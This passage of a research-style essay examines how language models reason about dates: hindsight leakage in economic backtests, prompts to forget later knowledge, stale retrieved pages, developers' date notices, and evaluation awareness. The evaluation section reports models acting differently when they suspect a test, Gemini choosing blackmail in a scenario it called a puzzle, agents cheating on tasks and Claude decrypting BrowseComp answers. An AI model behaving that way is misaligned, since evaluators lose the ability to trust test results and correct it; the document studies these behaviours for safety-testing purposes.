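A forecaster who followed the instruction would have the same information in both cases, namely general knowledge up to May 2002 and three current figures. The forecasts should therefore be the same, apart from random variation. If they differ, the model may be using the date to recall what happened in 2005 and 2006.

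The researchers tested Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1 on 80 quarterly dates from May 2005 to February 2025. For each date and each variable (interest rates, inflation and economic growth), they collected 100 forecasts with the real date and 100 with the fake one. Every model failed for every variable, even after a strict correction for making 80 comparisons. The differences between the two sets of forecasts were especially large around the financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic.

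All three models forecast lower growth, inflation and interest rates when figures from November 2008 carried their real date. They usually treated the figures as the start of a recession. When the same figures carried the date 2030, the models put more weight on the risk of rising inflation. The real date raised their growth forecasts for figures from May 2021, because they treated those figures as part of a recovery from the pandemic.

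Reading the models' explanations would not have exposed every leak. DeepSeek-V3.1 often gave sensible reasons for expecting a recession in 2008 without mentioning any forbidden event, and only the comparison with 2030 made those reasons suspect. Other leaks were obvious. In a related test that allowed knowledge up to the forecast date, Qwen3 had to forecast July 2009 inflation as if it were 15 August 2008, and it cited a sharp fall in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009.

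That related test sets the last permitted date to the forecast date, as an ordinary backtest does. The models failed it too, but the result is harder to interpret. A forecaster in May 2021 could legitimately use what it knew about the pandemic, which the fake date would make less relevant. Even so, this difference is a problem for backtests, because a model remembers the conditions around past dates in detail and will not have such memories for future dates.

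Failing the main test doesn't prove hindsight either. A careful forecaster might be less certain about 2030 because the economy could have changed a lot since 2002. To check, Eliseev and Seleznev varied the fake date up to 2035 while allowing knowledge up to August 2025. The forecasts usually changed much less than they did between real and fake dates. Qwen3's growth forecasts varied with the season, but comparing the same months still left large differences. Hindsight remains the best explanation for most of the failures, though the tests cover only three models, all of which answer without a separate reasoning stage.

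### Can a prompt make a model forget?

Telling a model to ignore what it knows about later events changes what it says more easily than what knowledge it uses. Similarly, a year in the system prompt changes the year a model states more easily than its verb tenses. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* found that instructions to ignore later knowledge often fail when a later event matters only indirectly. It also tested changes in the meaning of words. For example, a model told to act as if its cutoff were 2010 should describe "TikTok" as the sound of a clock, because the video app didn't exist yet. The prompts succeeded on about 70% of these questions.

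*Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* tried to improve the results on indirect questions. In the method that worked best overall, the model restates its assumed cutoff in a sentence, recalls some relevant facts with their dates, and then answers. The table shows how often each model chose the answer that fit the earlier cutoff.

| Model | Cutoff instruction alone | With "Let's think step by step" | With the cutoff restated and dated facts recalled |
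|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.5% | 25.1% | 66.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39.0% | 32.6% | 58.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.6% | 61.2% | 70.2% |

Thinking step by step made GPT-4o much worse. The researchers suggest that writing out steps leads a model to recall relevant facts from after the cutoff, which influence its answer. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that models trained to reason did better on indirect questions. Perhaps those models use their reasoning to check whether each fact is allowed, while GPT-4o lists whatever seems relevant.

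The researchers also asked Llama 3.3 whether 900 historical events had ever happened, with cutoffs from zero to nine years before each event. The correct answer was always no. The model answered correctly 72% of the time with the cutoff instruction alone and 90% with the best method.

Even the better prompts leave enough hindsight to make a backtest unreliable. Suppose a model can forecast 60% of outcomes correctly without hindsight. If the instruction fails on a third of the questions, and the model recalls the right outcome each time, it will score about 73% and would appear better than a model that can forecast 70% without hindsight.

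Other methods don't depend on the model following instructions. *DatedGPT* (2026) trains a separate model for each year using only text available by then. This prevents hindsight if the dates on the training text are right, but each model learns from only about 100 billion tokens, roughly a sixtieth of Olmo 3's pre-training text. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026) tries to reduce the influence of remembered outcomes while a model generates its answer, without retraining. Researchers can also hide company names so that a model can't recall what happened to the companies, but *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025) notes that this may also remove useful meaning.

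Retrieval can also expose a model to later information. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) warns that someone may have edited an old web page after its publication date, so a model in a 2008 backtest could read a correction from 2010. It recommends data preserved as it stood at the time, with a clear record of where it came from. *FINCOSMOS* (2026) uses ordinary programs to check that an AI agent's data and backtest stay within the permitted period, and fails any run that doesn't. Such checks can catch documents from outside that period, but not later information the model learned in training.

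### Which date should win?

A developer can have a good reason to give a model a false date. In the post *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, one developer described testing an agent that schedules events. The test used search results saved on a particular day, so the model had to assume the same date on every run. The developer told four models to behave as though it were 6 February 2026, then asked each for the date.

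GPT-5.2 and two Gemini 3 models answered 6 February. GPT-5 mini answered 12 February. It explained that OpenAI's system message gave that date, and it ranked that message above the developer's instruction. The other three models mentioned no conflict, so the test doesn't show whether they had received a second date and ignored it. The developer asked OpenAI to let customers remove or replace the date it inserts.

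GPT-5 mini's answer was defensible, because "What is the date?" could mean the real date or the assumed one. An instruction to behave as though it is 6 February is not a claim that it is, so a model can schedule the event from 6 February and still give 12 February if someone asks for the real date.

The wording of a system prompt often shows whether a developer intends a false date. Suppose the prompt reads "Today is 12 June 2026", but the platform's clock shows 5 December. Someone probably typed the June date by hand and forgot to change it, so the model should use the December date. If the prompt reads "Answer as if it were 12 June 2026", the model should use the June date.

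A model can legitimately assume another date for backtests, repeatable tests, fiction, historical questions and planning, as when someone asks what they should have packed if it were already March. But an assumed date should not settle questions about the real world. If a user says it is 2031 and a confidentiality agreement has therefore expired, a model with access to a clock should check the date before sharing the confidential document. An agent should do the same before making a payment or deleting records that it must keep until a certain date.

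Letting developers set the platform's date for a test, as the developer requested, would remove the conflict and keep test prompts in the same form as real ones. Recording who set the date would then be important, because developers can train models to behave differently depending on the apparent date. Zahran and colleagues found that none of 11 widely used evaluation programs fixes the date by default, and they recommend fixing it and reporting it with the results.

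### Defences against false dates

Researchers have tested several ways to stop old documents from misleading models:

| Defence | Study | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rank newer documents higher | Ahmed and colleagues | Errors from outdated documents fell by 4.6 to 10 points when dates were right. The gain was small without dates, and wrong dates could favour outdated documents. |
| State when the old advice stopped applying | Ahmed and colleagues | Two large models stopped following the old advice at the right time in 47 to 50 of 50 cases. |
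| Have a program choose the right version of a page first | Oh and colleagues | Accuracy rose by 15 to 31 points on questions about the earlier of two dates. |
| Tell the model to ignore collection dates | Oh and colleagues | Swapping the dates still cost five open models 38 to 51 points. |
| Let the model reason before answering | Oh and colleagues | The loss from swapped dates fell from 30 to 11 points in Qwen3.5-35B. |

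Telling a model when advice stopped applying works much better than giving it the dates alone. When Ahmed and colleagues gave models the same document with a current date either before or after the advice changed, the models adjusted only slightly. A document's date shows when someone wrote it, but the model must still work out whether the advice applies now. Official sources could help by marking a replaced page with the date it stopped applying. But this defence, like ranking by date and choosing a version, depends on accurate records, so someone who can falsify those records can defeat it.

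None of these studies directly tested whether a model can detect a false date by comparing it with the document's content. A page dated 2023 that describes an event from 2025 must have the wrong date or a later edit. The check is weaker when the false date is too late. The old visa page, relabelled as November 2026, might contain nothing that contradicts its new date. A model could notice that the page links to a form the government has withdrawn or mentions no event after early 2023, but many accurate pages don't mention recent events either.

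The date a search engine first indexed the page would be more useful here. If that was March 2023, November 2026 can only be the date of a revision, and an archived copy would show whether the fee had changed. But a search engine may find a page long after its publication, and a site's owner can move old text to a new address. Searching for an exact sentence from the page might turn up the earlier copy. These studies didn't test this defence either, and it would work only if the search tool gave the model the date of first indexing.

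Independent sources can help too. In the visa example, the government's page should outweigh any number of travel sites, whatever their dates, because outdated copies may outnumber current ones. Ahmed and colleagues tested ranking by date on sets with two outdated documents for every current one, so following the majority would have given the wrong answer every time.

A model should normally trust a system clock over retrieved text for the present date. A page that says "today is 3 March 2024" was at best correct when it was written, and anyone can write a false one. Clocks can be wrong too, but large errors are often easy to notice. A clock that shows 1970 must be wrong because that date is before any language model's cutoff, and one that shows June 2026 is probably wrong if several independent news sites carry articles from December 2026. If the clock seems wrong and a deadline depends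 on the date, the model should ask the user or check a second clock.

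## Do unfamiliar dates make a model think it is being tested?

An unexpected date can make a model suspect it is being tested. Several published reasoning traces show this, most clearly those of Gemini 3 Pro, but researchers don't appear to have measured how much of a model's suspicion comes from dates. A model that suspects a test may behave better or worse, depending largely on what it thinks the test is for.

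### Evaluation awareness and how researchers measure it

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition or belief that it is being tested rather than in real use. Developers use safety tests to decide whether to release a model and which safeguards to add (Anthropic, *Building strong safety evaluations*, 2026). If the model acts differently when it suspects a test, the results may not show how it will treat real users. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model said too often that it was in a test.

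The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to ask the model about it. The Situational Awareness Dataset (Laine et al., 2024) includes questions about whether a short text came from testing or real use. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) gives an example in which someone asks for a lecture on a project-planning technique. In 2025, Needham and colleagues built a larger test from 1,000 whole transcripts.

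In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) updated this method with 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five questions about a transcript and scored the transcript by the share of answers that pointed to a test. They calculated the AUROC, the chance that a random test transcript scores higher than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. Twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. Li and colleagues treat these figures as an upper limit, because a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted.

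Researchers can also check whether a model mentions being tested in what it writes while it works. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), the UK AI Security Institute gave models simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company, with opportunities to sabotage safety research. When allowed to reason, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a possible test in 36.3% of cases and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. The rate can rise quickly during training. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, by Marius Hobbhahn of the safety lab Apollo Research, describes an increase from 2% to 20.6% within one run of reinforcement learning.

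A trace shows only the suspicions that a model writes down, so some researchers look at internal states instead. Heidari and colleagues used 16 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt introduced a real user and the other an AI evaluator. They averaged the differences between the resulting internal states to get a direction, then scored new prompts by how far the model's state lay along it. In six open models, these scores separated test questions from real chats with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test questions contained no sign that the model was aware of being tested, and the scores barely correlated with what the models wrote. The scores may partly reflect differences in style between exam questions and chat messages, which a model could represent without judging whether it is being tested.

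Using Claude Mythos 5.2's internal states, Anthropic found that the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and let that affect a choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) takes these figures from Anthropic's system card, a developer's report on a new model, and objects that the card gives little information about whether the model behaved better or worse as a result.

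Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported in June that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within months.

### The newsletter that Gemini took for fiction

*Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, posted in November 2025, describes how a writer asked Gemini 3 Pro to edit a nearly finished newsletter about recent events in AI. The system prompt gave the date as 18 November 2025. The model's reasoning included a plan to treat the newsletter as "a purely fictional scenario with 2025 as the date" and edit it for flow and consistency.

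The model's two main reasons were that it believed November 2025 was in the future and that GPT-5, which OpenAI had released that August, was not a real model. In another chat, the writer had the model collect recent news and then asked whether it was being evaluated. In its reasoning, the model denied that Gemini 3 existed.

The writer also found that Gemini 3 could reproduce the BIG-bench canary string, a unique code that benchmark makers put in their files so that developers can keep those files out of training data, and concluded that Google probably trained the model on a broad set of benchmarks. A model trained on many tests might well be quick to suspect that it is being tested. But the string could also have come from web pages that quote it, and training on benchmarks wouldn't explain why the model's reasons concerned dates and new products.

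One reader replied that the effect appears only when a prompt implies a date in late 2025, a period the model's training data covered only in forecasts and fiction. The reader asked for an example in which the model couldn't infer the date.

The published traces fit this reply, since both reasons involve things newer than the model's memory. Google DeepMind's fine-tuning experiments show that the reply can't be the whole explanation, but it suggests that "evaluation-paranoid" is too broad. The model first concluded that the text was fictional, and a test is only one reason someone might give it fiction.

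*Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* includes an earlier trace in which a user told Gemini 2.5 that it was April 2025. The model rated a typo as the most likely explanation and listed a test of its date awareness among the other possibilities.

*You can't eval GPT5 anymore* describes another case, in which the model's suspicion was correct. GPT-5 mini was in a simulation by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, and noticed that the simulation's date conflicted with the date OpenAI had inserted. Two incompatible dates are better evidence of a simulation than one unfamiliar date.

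### Which dates are evidence of a test?

If a model is given a current date earlier than its training cutoff, that date must be wrong, but the error could come from an old prompt or a broken clock as well as from a test.

Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 conversations are tests, and that every conversation states a date. Suppose also that the date is before the model's cutoff in 20 of the tests, because those tests are old, and in 50 of the 9,900 real conversations.

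| Date given | Tests | Real conversations | Chance of a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cutoff | 20 | 50 | 29% |
| After the cutoff | 80 | 9,850 | 0.8% |

Before reading the date, the model should put the chance that it is being tested at 1%. A date before its cutoff should raise that chance a lot, and a date after its cutoff should lower it slightly. Gemini 3 instead treated a date after its cutoff as a sign that the situation was invented, even though nearly every real user would have given it such a date.

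The figures are invented, and if test designers always used the current date, the date in the second row would be slightly stronger evidence of a test. But a date after the cutoff could be strong evidence only if it were much more common in tests than in real use. That is hardly possible, because nearly all real use happens after the cutoff.

### An experiment that would isolate the date

In the traces, models mention dates when they suspect they are being tested, but a model's stated reason may not be what caused its suspicion. To find out whether the date was the cause, researchers would need to change only the date.

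Existing studies each do part of this. *Trilemma* (2026) sorts agents' remarks that a scenario is artificial into categories, including remarks that time is simulated or moves forward only when the agent uses a tool. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues changed only the date in the system prompt, but they measured accuracy, not suspicion. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) added one short note at a time to otherwise identical prompts. On harmful requests, a note that the conversation was a scored safety evaluation changed the models' behaviour by 13.8 points on average, compared with 2.5 points for a note that the company logged responses to improve its service.

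Researchers could use the same design for dates. They would write scenarios about invented events and give each one several versions:

- no date at all
- a date one year before the model's cutoff
- the real date
- a date three years after the cutoff
- the real date, with one irrelevant detail changed, such as an invoice number

Every date in the scenario's documents should shift with the main date, so that no version contradicts itself. The version with the new invoice number would show how much suspicion varies when nothing important has changed. Another version could include two conflicting dates, to compare the effect of a contradiction with that of an unfamiliar date. Testing models with different cutoffs would show whether they respond to the calendar year or to its distance from their training cutoff.

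The researchers should measure suspicion in all three ways and also record what the model does. If a model mentions a test in 17% of runs with the real date, as the early version of Opus 4.5 did in the British scenarios, about 400 runs with each date would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 25%. They should spread those runs over many scenarios, since repeated runs of one scenario tend to resemble each other. Including real conversations with edited dates would show whether an odd date also makes a model suspicious of genuine users.

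### Would permanent suspicion make a model safe?

Some readers welcomed the news about Gemini 3. They reasoned that if a model always suspects a test, it will never misbehave, so perhaps developers should train all models to be suspicious. Their argument holds only if suspicion improves behaviour and never goes away.

Some models behave better when they suspect they are being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2 on a task that offered an easy way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a statement that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same statement lowered Fable 5.1's cheating rate only from 57% to 53%. These are quick results from a single task.

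Models can respond in opposite ways to being told that they are being evaluated. *The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace* reports that when the system prompt said safety researchers would review the response, Claude Opus 4.7 became about 34 points less likely to refuse harmful requests, while Qwen3-235B became 22 points more likely to refuse. Neither model mentioned the evaluation in its reasoning trace on the prompts used for this comparison, so someone reading the traces would have missed the cause.

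A model's idea of what the test is for may explain much of this variation. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it the test's correct aim substantially improved its results, and telling it a wrong aim substantially worsened them. This effect may also help explain the result for Fable 5.2, since the added line said that the benchmark measured behaviour.

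Google DeepMind's *models may behave worse when eval aware* gives the strongest evidence against the argument. The researchers studied Gemini in three sets of artificial scenarios and had another model classify what Gemini thought was happening:

| What Gemini took the scenario to be | Unethical actions, compared with its average |
|---|---|
| A trap, such as an attempt to trick it into a violation | Fewer |
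| A safety test | Fewer |
| A puzzle or test of ability | More |
| A simulation or role-play without real consequences | More |

In one scenario, an executive is about to erase the AI system that Gemini is playing, and Gemini has evidence of his affair. Gemini described this in one trace as "a classic puzzle setup" whose solution was blackmail. It acted unethically almost as often when it clearly recognised a scenario as artificial as it did across all scenarios.

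The researchers chose these scenarios because Gemini's results were striking, and they note that their comparison doesn't prove that its beliefs caused its actions. The finding still matters for dates because when Gemini disbelieves a date, it tends to call the situation fiction, satire or a hypothetical, which are closer to the simulation row than to the safety-test row. In another of the scenarios, a clinic's patient records have gaps before an audit, and the model must either invent the missing data or let the clinic fail. A model that took a real clinic's 2026 records for fiction could invent patient data, judging it harmless.

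Recognising a test correctly doesn't guarantee good behaviour either. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes some runs in which Claude Opus 4.6 worked out that it was taking BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find online, and decrypted the answers. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents recognised a well-known public test during a real incident.

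The assumption that suspicion never goes away has some merit. Souly and colleagues point out that a test can still represent real use fairly well if the task makes a model equally suspicious in both. A model that was equally suspicious of everything would therefore be easier to test, however it behaved.

But a capable model could learn that a situation is real, for instance by checking public records or seeing the effects of its actions. Suspicion based on dates is particularly likely to fade, because the next model's training text will include real news from the year the previous model thought was fictional. Developers would then be releasing a model they had never observed behaving without suspicion. They can try to suppress the internal signs of awareness during a test, but this can have side effects that make the results harder to interpret.

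A better aim is for the model to act the same way whether or not it suspects a test. Anthropic asks for this in its constitution for Claude, in a passage that cheema quotes, and calls it prudent "to behave as if the consequences may be real". A model can follow that advice and still accurately estimate how likely it is that it's being tested. Even if it is 95% sure that a patient's records are invented, the 5% chance that they are real is reason enough not to falsify them.

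### Choosing a date for a safety test

A test designer has to decide what date, if any, to show the model. Each choice can mislead the model or reveal that it is being tested.

| Choice | Advantage | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed past date | Every run uses the same text, and saved documents stay consistent. | Models with later cutoffs can tell that the date is false. |
| The real date | It matches ordinary use. | Saved documents become outdated, and scores can vary from day to day. |
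| No date | It can't contradict anything else in the prompt. | The model has to guess, and may take recent documents for fiction. |
| A fixed future date | No current model remembers anything later. | The platform's clock may contradict it, and the date will eventually pass. |

A fixed past date can also distort comparisons between models. For example, a scenario set on 12 March 2026 falls after GPT-5.6 Sol's cutoff of 16 February but before GPT-6 Astra's cutoff of 30 April, so only the newer model has grounds to reject the date. If GPT-6 Astra behaves better in the test, it may be safer, or it may have realized from the date that it was being tested.

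Using the real date avoids this problem but makes runs harder to repeat. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues changed the date in the prompt from 26 to 27 June 2024, the top two models on a test of general knowledge swapped places. They recommend removing the date where possible, or otherwise using one fixed date and reporting it. This is sensible for a test of accuracy, where the date is irrelevant, but a safety test also has to resemble real use. Leaving out the date is realistic for some API programs, but less so for chat apps.

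For most safety tests, it is probably best to use the real date and have software shift every other date in the scenario by the same number of whole weeks, so that a Monday meeting stays on a Monday. This works for invented emails and records, but designers would have to replace real news and saved search results. They could also run part of the test with a fixed date later than every tested model's cutoff. If those results differ from the real-date results by more than results differ between two ordinary dates, the date is affecting the test.

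A believable date removes only one of the clues a model can use to recognise a test. The UK AI Security Institute copied the tools and working patterns of a real coding assistant so closely that the best model it tested could tell the imitation from real use only 62% of the time on ordinary tasks. The same models recognised the sabotage scenarios as tests more easily, which suggests that the task itself was a clue.

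## What do developers tell their models about dates, and does it work?

Developers also have to decide what to tell models about dates during ordinary use. Anthropic and Google publish their instructions or advice, and users have uncovered some of what OpenAI adds to prompts. All three companies have told models when their knowledge ends. There is good evidence that web search improves answers about recent events, but much less evidence that any wording stops a model from disbelieving those events. A wrong cutoff in the prompt can also do harm. According to user reports, two OpenAI models denied having more than a year's worth of knowledge that they did have, and a hidden prompt was the likely cause in at least one case.

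### How Anthropic's wording developed

Anthropic has used the same comparison since at least July 2024. In the system prompt on *Claude Opus 3 系统提示* (2026), the company gives the current date, says that Claude's knowledge was last updated in August 2023, and tells Claude to answer as "a highly informed individual in August 2023" would when talking to someone from the current date. Anthropic reissued the prompt with the same wording on 29 May 2026, when Claude's knowledge was 33 months out of date. Newer prompts keep the comparison and add to it.

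| Model and date of prompt | Stated cutoff | Instructions on later events |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3, July 2024 | August 2023 | Answer as an informed person from that month would, and mention this when relevant. |
| Claude Opus 4.7, April 2026 | End of January 2026 | Also say explicitly that Claude often can't know about later events. For officeholders, give the latest known name and say that it may be outdated. |
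| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | End of June 2026 | Also neither confirm nor deny later claims that Claude can't check without search. Suggest web search, and mention the cutoff only when relevant. |

An informed person who had heard no news since June would know that ministers resign and companies release products. If asked in December who the finance minister was, they would name the one they remembered and add that she might have left. They also wouldn't be surprised to hear news they had missed.

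But a well-informed person in June 2026 would know that month's news well, while a model has read little about it. Anthropic's newer phrase, "reliable knowledge cutoff", allows for this better than the Opus 3 wording, which suggests a database that is complete up to a date. For Fable 5.1, however, Willison notes that Anthropic's documentation gives June 2026 as both the reliable cutoff and the training cutoff, so the reliable period includes the months the model has read least about. The rule about later claims doesn't cover an event from May, so if a user mentions one that the model doesn't remember, the model may wrongly deny it. Anthropic could reduce this risk by telling Claude that its coverage of the last few months before the cutoff is thin.

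Anthropic tells Fable 5.1 that it "neither confirms nor denies" claims about events after June 2026 that it can't verify without search, because its memory contains no evidence either way. If a user says that the finance minister resigned in October, the model can say who held the post in June and that it can't tell whether she has left.

Taken literally, the rule goes too far. It would stop Claude from denying that someone who died in 2019 gave an interview in October 2026, and would require the same answer to a claim that is 95% likely to be true as to one that is 5% likely. If the user has pasted in a newspaper article about the resignation, Claude should attribute the news to the paper, because declining to confirm or deny it ignores good evidence. Anthropic leaves some room for judgement by saying only that Claude "often" can't know.

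The instructions on warnings are also in tension. Anthropic wants Fable 5.1 to mention its cutoff only when relevant, presumably because a warning on every answer would be tiresome. But it also wants a warning wherever newer information could supersede what the model learned in training, which includes most subjects outside mathematics and settled history.

Anthropic also tells Opus 3 and Fable 5.1 that earlier messages giving a different cutoff may be accurate, because users can switch models during a conversation. Without this explanation, a model might adopt the previous model's cutoff or treat the earlier message as a mistake.

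Besides these prompts, Claude receives instructions that Anthropic doesn't publish. Fable 5.1's answers to Willison's questions described some that Anthropic adds when features such as web search are on. The published wording is mostly useful when search is off. There seems to be no published comparison of Claude's answers with and without this wording, so the only support for it is the reasoning behind it.

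### The notice about export controls

Claude Opus 5's training text ends in May 2026, and Anthropic released the model on 24 July. In between, the company released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, then suspended access to both on 12 June to comply with export controls from the US Department of Commerce. It restored access on 1 July, the day after the department lifted the controls. Willison (2026) reproduces the notice given to Opus 5 about these events.

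Without the notice, a question about the suspension would look like a trick, because Opus 5's training wouldn't cover either model's release and a government order that cuts off an AI product three days after launch sounds like fiction. Claude could defensibly reply that it can't confirm the story, but that would seem evasive from Anthropic's own chatbot, and denying the story would be worse.

Anthropic gives Claude the dates and a link to its public statement, so that Claude can answer precisely and users can check. It then tells Claude that the events came after the training cutoff and that Claude knows about them "only from this notice". This explains why Claude has no memory of the events, and lets it answer honestly if someone asks how it knows about them.

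In the notice, Anthropic also tells Claude to confirm the suspension matter-of-factly if asked, and to treat export controls like any other political topic by giving a fair account without personal opinions. Anthropic adds that things may have changed since it wrote the notice, so Claude should search for newer information if it can and otherwise suggest the company's website.

Anthropic's launch page for Fable 5 shows why that last instruction is useful. The page says the launch is happening "today", but it has also carried an apology for disrupted access and a promise to restore it. If the disruption was the June suspension, the apology is at least three days newer than the announcement below it, and the promise was out of date by 1 July. A model that read the page later could easily conclude that Fable 5 was still unavailable.

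A notice like this works only for events a developer expects people to ask about. Each one also makes the prompt longer in every conversation, so Anthropic couldn't cover all the news this way. Anthropic's updates to these prompts don't apply to the API, so another firm that builds on Opus 5 would have to write its own notices.

Anyone can also imitate such a notice. In the Fable 5.1 prompt, Anthropic warns that users can add text to their messages and attribute it to the company, and tells Claude to be cautious about such text. The same account of a suspension is therefore strong evidence in the system prompt but weak evidence in a user's message.

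### Google's advice for Gemini 3

Google leaves more of this to developers. In *Does the Gemini API natively know the current date*, a thread on Google's developer forum, users concluded that the API does not supply the date. In its guide to writing prompts, *提示设计策略*, Google suggests sentences for developers to add when they use Gemini 3 Flash. One tells the model to follow the supplied date when it writes search queries, and ends "Remember it is 2026 this year." Another gives the model's knowledge cutoff as January 2025.

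Google has good reason to mention search queries. In *Cursor+Sonnet4 thinks it's 2024?*, a user of the code editor Cursor reported in May 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4 kept adding "2024" to its web searches. Telling the model the date seemed to help. An old year in a query tends to bring up old pages, which can then seem to confirm that it is still that year.

But Google's reminder goes out of date every January. An earlier version gave the year as 2025. From 1 January 2027, a program that still uses the current version will give the model conflicting instructions to follow the supplied date and to remember that it is 2026. Kim's study of retired models suggests that many developers change their programs only when something breaks, and an old year in a prompt may not cause an obvious failure. Having the program insert the date from a clock is safer. Anthropic does this with a placeholder, which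 Willison found a few lines from the end of the Fable 5.1 prompt. Putting it near the end saves computation, because the system can reuse its processing of all the text before the first change.

In the same prompt, Anthropic uses a fixed date for copyright, allowing Claude to reproduce song lyrics and poems first published before 1929. American copyright in works from that period lasts 95 years, so the right threshold was 1929 in 2024 but 1931 by 2026. Here the old date only makes Claude a little too cautious. Anthropic also tells Claude to rely on what it knows of a work's date rather than the user's word. That is reasonable, because someone who wants the lyrics has a motive to give a false date, and a model's memory is a good check on the age of a famous song.

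In a separate guide for its cloud customers, Google warns that Gemini 3 may fall back on its training data when a hypothetical scenario contradicts that data. Google's example is a prompt claiming that crabs are fictional. But a model that assumes it is 2024 may treat a genuine report from 2026 much like a hypothetical scenario.

Google's remedy is to tell the model to rely only on the supplied text and to treat anything else as "completely untruthful". This might make a model answer from a recent article, but it wouldn't make the model believe the article. Gemini 3.0 Pro already gave jefftk mostly correct answers while treating the news as fiction. The instruction also stops the model from using its memory to challenge a false document, so the model would probably adopt more false claims as well as more correct ones. The instruction suits an assistant that answers questions from a company's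 manual much better than one that reads the open web.

### The cutoffs that OpenAI adds

OpenAI has added dates to developers' prompts automatically. In *Unwanted injection into new GPT-4o model system messages by OpenAI*, a developer noticed that GPT-4o mini was receiving an extra sentence, "You are trained on data up to October 2023." A respondent on OpenAI's behalf confirmed this and explained that without the sentence, the model can't identify its training cutoff and makes more mistakes about the past year's events. OpenAI added the sentence itself, rather than asking developers to, because it wanted the model to work for people who don't read the documentation. The respondent conceded that OpenAI should have documented the change.

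The sentence OpenAI added had side effects. When a developer's own instructions were very short, the model sometimes replied to the added sentence, with answers such as "Yes, that's correct!" Another developer, whose program retrieved documents from 2024, worried that the model would treat them as being from the future. The sentence doesn't conflict with those documents, but a model that treats its cutoff as the present will make that mistake, so it also needs the current date.

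OpenAI gave GPT-5 the current date and its training cutoff in a hidden system prompt. In *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, Willison (2025) asked the model for the date through the API without supplying it, and the model answered correctly. When he added a system prompt telling it to speak French, it gave the same date in French. *TO OPENAI*, a complaint on the company's forum, reproduces the hidden lines, which gave the current date and a cutoff of October 2024. That cutoff was about right, since OpenAI's published cutoff for GPT-5 is September 2024.

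Users report that later models had a badly wrong cutoff. dmarkin, in *`gpt-5.4` system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06*, found that GPT-5.4 gave its cutoff as June 2024, attributed that date to its system prompt, and would not confirm later facts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4* gives the cutoff as 31 August 2025, 14 months later. One person reproduced the problem and promised to raise it with OpenAI's team, and another user got news from as late as June 2025 without web search. Shankar's quizzes also suggest that the model's knowledge extends to about its published cutoff.

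In *Stealth Model Swap?*, users report the same date, June 2024, from GPT-5.5, although OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* gives the model's cutoff as 1 December 2025. One user got a cutoff of June 2024 from the model in two products and August 2025 in a third. Without web search, the newest OpenAI model it could name was GPT-4o, released in May 2024. Another user asked for the latest news of the war in Ukraine and got an account that stopped in June 2024. The first user suspected that OpenAI was secretly substituting an older model. Someone who had contacted OpenAI's internal team replied with three possible causes: an outdated self-description, the routing of requests to other models, and an inconsistency in the documentation. The thread ends without establishing the cause.

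A wrong line in the prompt could explain these answers without any substitution. Paleka, Qian and their colleagues had already found that changing the cutoff or date in a prompt changed what GPT-4o and GPT-5 claimed to know. Someone could test GPT-5.5 similarly by asking multiple-choice questions about events in 2025, with search off, and stating a cutoff of June 2024 in half the runs and December 2025 in the other half. If the model did well with the June 2024 cutoff, or better with the December 2025 one, it must have learned about those events. If it did no better than chance with either, an older model would be the more likely explanation.

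A stated cutoff that is too early makes a model too ready to accept false reports, while one that is too late makes it reject real news that it could never have learned. Suppose a source that is right 95% of the time reports a major event from January 2025 that GPT-5.4 doesn't remember. With the correct cutoff, the missing memory is strong evidence against the report and lowers its probability to perhaps 28%. If the model assumes that its knowledge ends in June 2024, it will leave the probability at 95%. A developer who is unsure of the date should therefore choose a slightly early one if denying real events is the bigger worry, but an error of 14 months leaves much of the model's knowledge unused.

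### When a date has the rank of an instruction

A developer can't necessarily correct a wrong date by stating the right one. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, includes a "chain of command". *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that instructions from OpenAI, developers and users have different levels of authority, and that when instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with more authority.

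Ranking by authority works for instructions, but a date is a fact, and higher authority doesn't make it correct. GPT-5 mini ranked by authority when it kept OpenAI's date over the one a developer had told it to assume. A model doing the same could keep a wrong cutoff of June 2024 even though the developer had copied the right one from OpenAI's website.

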